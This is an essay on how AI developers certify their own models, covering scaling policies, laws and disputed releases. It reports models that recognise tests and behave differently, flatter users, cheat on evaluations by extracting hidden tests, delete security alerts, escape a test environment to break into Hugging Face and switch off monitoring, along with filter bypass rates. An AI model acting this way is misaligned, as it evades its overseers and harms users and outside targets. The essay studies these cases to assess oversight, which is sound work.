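Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, must pass staff criticism of the risk report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. This step was missing before the Challenger launch, when managers at Marshall decided that the dispute over the O-rings did not need to go any higher. But Anthropic's board and trust usually receive the criticism only after the decision. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review does not cover whether its conclusions were right.

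Anthropic has loosened its rules on proceeding despite a known risk. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, it could release a model only if the model was far enough from the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. In version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not unconditionally promise to meet the industry-wide standards itself. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

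Anthropic can now acknowledge that the overall risk from AI is high and still release a model, on the grounds that the model adds little to the danger from rival models. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the risk report must explain how the comparison with competitors affected the assessment, and the board and trust must approve the report. Anthropic has kept a firmer commitment to delay if it has a model that can largely automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In that case, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

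### Showing that a danger is absent

A model usually passes a test for dangerous abilities by failing at a task, which is weaker evidence of safety than a brake stopping an aircraft. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. An evaluator who tries 50 times has a roughly 61 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing no success, while a criminal who tries 500 times has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

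Safeguards are also hard to test because small changes in a request can change the model's response. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments in which formatting changes alone switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 per cent. A refusal in a test is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request when it is formatted differently.

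As models improve, developers find it harder to claim that the models lack a dangerous ability. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also began publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, so that its case for safety no longer depended entirely on the models lacking dangerous abilities.

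Applying that threshold takes a lot of judgment. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so if models' effective scale normally grows ninefold a year, it would grow 81-fold (9²). Anthropic has to estimate the normal rate, the current rate and the cause of any difference, and it can count progress that it expects but has not yet seen.

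The July revision also settled how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, because threefold annual progress would take two years to reach ninefold. Under the revised wording this does not cross the threshold, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend gives less reason to expect one.

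Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic made this change in good faith, but it did publish its reasons, and before long it said it had met the threshold even under the new wording. It told investors this on 10 November 2026, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In a system card dated the previous day, it said that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

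The difference could still matter because Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold. Read literally, the rule does not apply when the company, rather than a model, is judged to have crossed it.

OpenAI has also changed what it measures. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. The revised framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

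### When the model recognises the test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of evaluations and ordinary use from 61 datasets, and asked models which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it had an 83% chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

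A model's ability to recognise safety tests is a problem for certification only if it changes the model's behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, presents evidence that it does. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for instance by hiding information from its user, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be under evaluation. When the researchers altered that reasoning, models acted covertly less often if they believed they were being tested and more often if they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests.

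Anthropic reported in September 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. The model probably suspected tests more often than that, because a model can do so without mentioning it. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with suspecting a test, the model misbehaved more in some tests. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model recognised tests so often that the results would have shown little about whether it pursues the aims its developers intend.

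These figures come from different tests and older models, so they do not form a trend. They do show that a developer cannot assume a falling rate of misbehaviour means better behaviour, since the model may instead have become better at spotting evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### What the law demands

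A law can require a developer to publish a safety policy, to follow that policy, or to meet a standard set by someone else. So far, American state laws mainly impose the first two requirements.

| Law | Publish a policy | Follow it | Meet an outside standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Submit it to the regulator, and publish a summary where necessary | Yes, for companies that sign the code | Partly |

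California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outsiders were involved. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

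SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A rule like this would have covered Arconic's selective disclosure to the BBA. Perkin-Elmer is a harder case because its engineers apparently believed their mirror was correct, and a court would have had to decide whether it was reasonable to dismiss contrary readings from two instruments. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company subject to the main duties.

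New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given courts a standard the developer had not written. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition.

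The EU comes closest to an outside standard. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it misleading information. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it must send the regulator a report on each model and must usually involve independent evaluators, but they write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

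A legal duty to follow a safety policy requires only what is in the policy the company chooses to put forward. In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover its legal obligations and kept the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports policy advocate Nathan Calvin's objection that this framework is weaker than the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and contains nothing binding on the use of models inside the company. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could break a promise in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* without breaching its duty to follow the compliance framework, though a false statement about what it had done could still be illegal.

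A separate legal framework can also widen the range of risks a company assesses. OpenAI (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks its legal framework covers, a year after dropping it from the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI probably included it because the EU's code names manipulation as a risk that developers must consider.

Levy and Perl argue that regulators in Europe, China and the United States have left out the essential step of stating acceptable risk as a number. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set a maximum failure rate for an AI system and the range of conditions under which that limit applies. A statistical test would then estimate whether the system stays below the limit.

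Levy and Perl demonstrate their method on an automatic braking system for cars. It suits brakes better than chatbots because it treats failures as random and excludes deliberate attacks, which are the main concern behind the thresholds for weapons and hacking. Aviation doesn't establish its rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone either, since showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers also analyse the design, and nobody can yet analyse a large AI model that way. Levy and Perl also point out that no airliner crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the main aviation standard, but this is less reassuring after the 737 MAX crashes, in which the software did what Boeing had designed it to do.

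### Why developers assess themselves

As with bridges and aircraft, the best argument for self-assessment is that the makers know the product and have access to it. The people who trained a model know what data it saw and which abilities surprised them, and can test versions that never leave the company. Some of the evidence is also sensitive. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details might help other companies speed up too (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

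The other argument for self-certification is speed. METR's review of the August risk report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July and came out on 5 November, nearly four months later (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). Four days later, Anthropic published the system card for a newer model. An outside body that had to approve every release would need to work much faster, or developers would have to wait.

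These are good reasons for developers to do much of the testing, but weaker reasons for them to have the final say. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided whether developers' safety arguments were adequate.

### Arguments in place of test scores

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and other industries followed. A safety case breaks the main claim into smaller ones and links each to its evidence, so a reviewer can see which claim a bad result would undermine. A safety case for Hubble's mirror would have had to state that the reflective null corrector was correctly assembled. A reviewer could then have asked what supported that claim and why measurements from two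 other instruments contradicted it.

Google DeepMind requires a safety case before general release of a model that has reached one of its thresholds, and OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026. In its August report, Anthropic makes a similar argument about AI systems that might act against their developers' intentions. One of its eight main claims is that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely".

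Anthropic supports that claim in four ways, including experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests. Each alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderately strong pieces of evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. If models tend to recognise tests, both the experience with earlier models and the latest results could be weaker evidence. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this is hardly an independent check on whether Claude is trustworthy.

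*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In aerospace, it says, an engine is safe to use because engineers made particular decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. AI developers mostly start their safety cases once the model exists, and argue that it is safe because testers could not find a problem. The paper recommends starting the work before training and continuing until the model is withdrawn, so that developers can change how they build the model when they identify a hazard. It also identifies a published template that supported a claim directly with evidence and left out the argument connecting the two.

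Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely gives formal approval to a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom they cite, objects that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. His worry seems justified when the person writing the case has the job of getting a product approved, because that person has a reason to look only for supporting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case collects evidence of risk throughout development. That would help, but the developer would still choose which evidence to include.

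OpenAI wants companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, starting with proof that they can monitor their models well enough (RBC-Ukraine, *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*). Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), sets out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. These would require developers to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or commercial release.

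## AI releases in which the measurements and the verdict were disputed

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In that case and in the main disputes over AI releases since, people have mostly argued about what a test result meant or which rule applied to it. No evidence seems to have emerged that anyone falsified a result.

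### GPT-4o: an update that users liked

An update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a few days after the withdrawal. The new version's results on automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. Some of the experts who had talked to the model were uneasy about its tone, but none identified the problem as sycophancy.

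OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI considered holding back the update based only on testers' impressions, but launched it because trial users liked it. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the experts. The trial was also poorly suited to finding this fault. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped make the model too agreeable, and the trial then assessed the model partly by the same kind of rating. Perkin-Elmer made a similar mistake when it polished Hubble's mirror to match a faulty instrument and used that instrument to declare the mirror correct.

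The testers were in a similar position to Roger Boisjoly, who could not quantify his concern about cold O-rings the night before Challenger's launch. OpenAI has since changed its rule and says it will now block a launch over a model's behaviour based on people's impressions, even when the numbers look good. It has also added tests for sycophancy.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and started withdrawing it the following Monday. Because software can be withdrawn, releasing it on incomplete evidence is more defensible than opening a bridge on incomplete evidence. But OpenAI acknowledged that many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and withdrawing the model could not undo anything they had done on its advice over the weekend.

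### GPT-5.3-Codex: a safeguard that depended on one phrase

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity under its own policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model met the required standard on all three of the company's tests of hacking ability. In one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for its predecessor.

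An attack counted as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. This rule suits a search for dangerous abilities because a real attacker can also keep trying, though it would be a terrible rule for testing a brake. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out and was taking precautions.

The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety promises, argued that OpenAI's precautions were incomplete because the High rating also required safeguards against misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. If OpenAI had left out safeguards its policy required, it might have broken California's SB 53, which had been in force for about a month.

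The dispute comes from the layout of a table in the *Preparedness Framework*, which describes each risk in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. In the risk column, OpenAI warns that a model that could get round the company's controls would be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the safeguards column, it requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of any model rated High in cybersecurity, without mentioning autonomy.

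OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had always meant the safeguards to apply only to models with both abilities. It explained this in the system card on the day of the release. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who also criticised Anthropic's compliance framework, as saying that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

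Calvin and the Midas Project have the better reading of the safeguards column. OpenAI's reading has some support in the table as a whole, since the risk those safeguards address is described as depending on autonomy. OpenAI may also have had little reason to notice the problem until a model was rated High. But it should have corrected the wording before the release. If an organisation explains what a criterion meant only when a product is about to fail it, the organisation will find it hard to show that it would have given the same explanation for a product that passed.

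#### The evidence on autonomy

Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were unnecessary only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for such autonomy. It relied on its experts' judgment and on substitutes such as a test of command-line work.

Some results in the system card conflicted with the verdict. A US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. In one simulated attack, the model set off so many alarms that the system locked it out. It then found a key in a log, used it to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and finished the task. After OpenAI closed that loophole, the model kept trying similar things without success.

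Some evidence also supported OpenAI's position. The model solved none of the problems in an outside company's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier models when instructed, but rarely acted deceptively. Being able to analyse software for many hours also doesn't show that a model can conduct an attack alone. GPT-5.3-Codex may well have lacked the autonomy in question.

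OpenAI's treatment of uncertainty is harder to defend. It could not rule out that the model had a dangerous hacking ability, so it assumed that it did. But it assumed the model was not dangerously autonomous, even though it had no good test for autonomy. Robert Lund of Thiokol described a similar reversal when he said his engineers "couldn't prove absolutely" that the booster would fail.

OpenAI had been monitoring its employees' use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, so the monitoring could not stop a harmful action. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. So if the requirement applied, OpenAI had by its own account not met it.

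#### Weaknesses that OpenAI found and accepted

OpenAI handled another set of bad results more openly. It had hired testers to defeat the filter meant to block dangerous hacking requests. They submitted 21 general-purpose methods of getting past it, and six worked on every example tested. Britain's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a method that worked on 78 per cent of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries at each.

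OpenAI decided that its own testers' findings should not block the release. It reasoned that the filter was only one layer of protection, that finding ways past it took skill and effort, and that it could still detect and ban the people who used them. It promised to repair the gaps but did not set a date. This is close to a proper waiver, because OpenAI published the failures alongside its reasons for accepting them.

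#### The official response

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and similar laws. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public ruling has settled whether OpenAI broke its policy. Gallagher, writing from the Midas Project's side in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a release.

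### GPT-5.6 Sol: three scores from one set of tests

In June 2026 the evaluator METR tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could write software. It gave the model more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimated the length of task the model could complete half the time. METR calls this the 50 per cent time horizon.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. On others, it included a way to reveal the hidden tests in its intermediate submissions. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules.

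| How the rule treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Ignored, with those attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The top of the second range is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model.

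The rule for scoring cheating can determine the verdict. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 40 per cent (two out of five) if the tasks it cheated on are excluded. If the criterion is 50 per cent, the model meets it only when cheating counts as success.

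Someone could make an honest case for each rule. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model can do within the rules. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets the result by any means, although finding the answer in a hidden file does not show that it could have worked the answer out. A developer that wanted to show its model was below a danger threshold would prefer to count cheating as failure, and one that wanted to advertise the model would prefer to count it as success, so the evaluator has to choose a rule before seeing the results. NASA and Thiokol failed to do this when they based their limit for O-ring erosion on damage they had already found.

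METR could have followed its standard rule and published only the 11.3-hour figure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this would have put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. Instead, METR published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement.

A rule fixed in advance can still be wrong for its purpose. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.3-Codex could help someone make biological weapons, it counted refusals as successes so that a model that declined to answer would not look less capable than it was. METR's standard rule has the opposite effect, making a model that cheats look less capable. In a test of whether a model is dangerous, it would be safer to count cheating as success and publish the result as an upper limit, however inflated it is.

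METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for automating AI research. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The trend is weak support, because the question was whether this model had departed from it. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post, though METR said their review had not changed any of its conclusions.

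METR found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported some of it. METR therefore thought OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. It added that a future model that misbehaved much less could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

### The Hugging Face attack and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from one of OpenAI's test environments, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A month earlier, METR had reported seeing GPT-5.6 Sol exploit bugs in test environments, but only in coding tasks.

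OpenAI had believed the test environment was isolated. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to the company that it had "failed to confirm" this (Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026)). If they are right, OpenAI relied on the environment's design without adequately checking that what was built matched it, much as Perkin-Elmer did with its reflective null corrector.

The attack revived the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex, because the models had reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI clearly had a model with long-range autonomy. The question is fair, but the attack is weak evidence about the February decision, because that decision concerned an older model.

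It also started a dispute about OpenAI's highest danger level, Critical, at which the *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Calvin and Johnston both said the models seemed to qualify. Johnston conceded that the severity wording was open to dispute, since the flaws the models used might not have been the most serious kind.

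That doubt affects only the first route. The second depends on whether Hugging Face counted as well protected and whether the method of attack was new, and OpenAI has defined neither term precisely enough to settle the question. People applying a criterion this loose have nearly as much discretion as the Macondo crew, who had no written criterion. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it was conducting a review. In September it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, which implied that GPT-5.6 Sol had not.

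#### What the lawsuits allege

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the start of October (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about it (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

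Bonta is suing under the state's unfair competition law and for public nuisance. SB 53 may have been of little use to him. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* relays a Politico report that the attack fell outside that law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a $2,500 penalty for each violation.

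According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* summarises Bonta's further allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs before July that its agents were escaping. If OpenAI's staff saw earlier escapes and came to regard them as tolerable, the case would resemble the drift that preceded the Challenger disaster, but if they missed them, the failure was one of monitoring.

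California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's October statement that AI agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). GPT-5.3-Codex had done something similar in a simulation eight months earlier, and OpenAI had published that too. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

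Florida has also sued, alleging that OpenAI concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). If a court agreed, OpenAI's conduct would partly resemble that of Arconic, which withheld a bad result from people who would have acted on it. But the accusations concern misleading statements and concealment, not invented test scores, and no court has yet ruled on California's.

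### Grok and Gemini: a limit and an old test

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a safety policy under which it could not release a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for writing software.

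A limit on lying may matter less for a program that only completes lines of code, but Gallagher objects that loss of control is most dangerous in a model acting on its own. A sound policy would have stated the exemption beforehand. The company narrowed the criterion until the result fell outside it, though nobody disputed or hid the result. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, reportedly scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. That could be a real improvement or the result of training aimed at the test, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

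Google's dispute was about whether safety evaluations of an existing model covered an updated product. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy calls for new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, because Deep Think ran on that model, and later said that Google had done additional ones.

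Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, and Gallagher infers that the Deep Think update had already been running on the new model. If so, Google had at first relied on an evaluation of a different model, as Kingspan relied on a fire test of its old foam. Her inference is unconfirmed, however. The cases also differ because Kingspan knew that its new foam had failed, whereas nothing suggests that the updated Deep Think failed any test.

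### Mythos 5: judging that a danger is absent

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both can be true, because a model could help greatly with known weapons and add little to anyone's ability to invent new ones. But a skilled team can use the same help for either purpose, so the verdict depends on a judgment about how much that help would contribute to new weapons.

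Anthropic had commercial reasons to decide that the threshold was still some way off. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original safety policy, has written that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities. Under the old rules, crossing some thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky does not believe the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. He is sympathetic to Anthropic, but his description of the pressure is more credible because it counts against his own side.

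The objection to the O-ring limit would apply to Anthropic's judgment only if Anthropic had drawn the line between known and novel weapons to suit Mythos 5. There is no evidence that it did.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a failing result that OpenAI obeyed

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The company did this rather than question the tests, look for an ambiguity in its policy or point to users who liked the model. It thereby kept the promise it had made after the GPT-4o episode to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

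It is less clear how much this decision reflects OpenAI's ordinary habits. OpenAI made it two months after the Hugging Face attack, when California had begun investigating and another embarrassing release would have been very damaging. The company faced no such scrutiny in April 2025, when the update was popular and a few testers were uneasy about it. Outsiders rarely hear about models that a company holds back, so OpenAI may have made similar decisions before.

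If OpenAI later releases a version of GPT-6.1 Astra that passes, it should publish the failed results alongside the pass and say what it changed in the model.

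## Which checks on self-certification work

OpenAI chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but a less worried company might have released it. The usual remedy for relying on a company's own judgement is an outside auditor, though companies often choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this arrangement for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment is probably the best evidence on what makes auditors tell the truth.

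### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney smoke, and reported to the state regulator. The regulator certified auditors, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

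The researchers worked with the regulator to randomly pick about half of 473 plants for new rules in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose figures best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

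Near the end, the engineers also made surprise checks at some of those other plants. The auditors there had reported only 7 per cent of airborne particle readings as above the legal limit, while 59 per cent of the engineers' readings were above it.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 per cent | About 5 per cent |
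| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it) | 73 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Engineers' particle readings in the same range | 19 per cent | 14 per cent |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though some readings still clustered just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. This suggests the problem was the old arrangement more than the character of particular auditors. In any year, roughly 30 per cent of plants filed no audit. Correcting for this reduces the improvement from 23 percentage points to 19, which is still large.

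Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, but this result is less secure because it partly reflects a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times over. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants were likely to face a serious penalty.

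Because the researchers introduced the new rules as a package, they cannot say how much each part contributed. The study lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have begun colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

The same scheme would not necessarily prevent rare disasters. An auditor who invented ten readings ran an 89 per cent risk (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that the engineers would repeat at least one, and they could do so with the same kind of equipment. Nobody can repeat a catastrophe to check an auditor's estimate of its probability. A rocket with a 1 per cent chance of exploding on each flight has about a 78 per cent chance (0.99²⁵) of surviving 25 flights, and if it does, an auditor who called it safe will look accurate.

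Repeating the measurements behind such a verdict can still help. A second laboratory could have burned one of Arconic's cassette panels, and a second optical test could have exposed the error in Hubble's mirror. Repeat checks would have helped less with Challenger, where people agreed on how much rubber had burned away but disagreed about what it meant.

### Outsiders who depend on the maker

An outside body can have a financial reason to please the maker, as the British certifiers of Grenfell Tower's cladding and insulation did. In 1990 the Los Angeles Times' *Jet Parts* reported that American suppliers of aircraft parts often threatened to leave independent testing laboratories that would not certify their parts. Most laboratories resisted, but one machine shop owner called some of those in Southern California "Certs R Us" shops. Reformers wanted the large manufacturers that bought the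 parts to pay for the tests, because these manufacturers would want good parts and the suppliers could no longer shop for a lenient laboratory. Very few manufacturers did this at the time.

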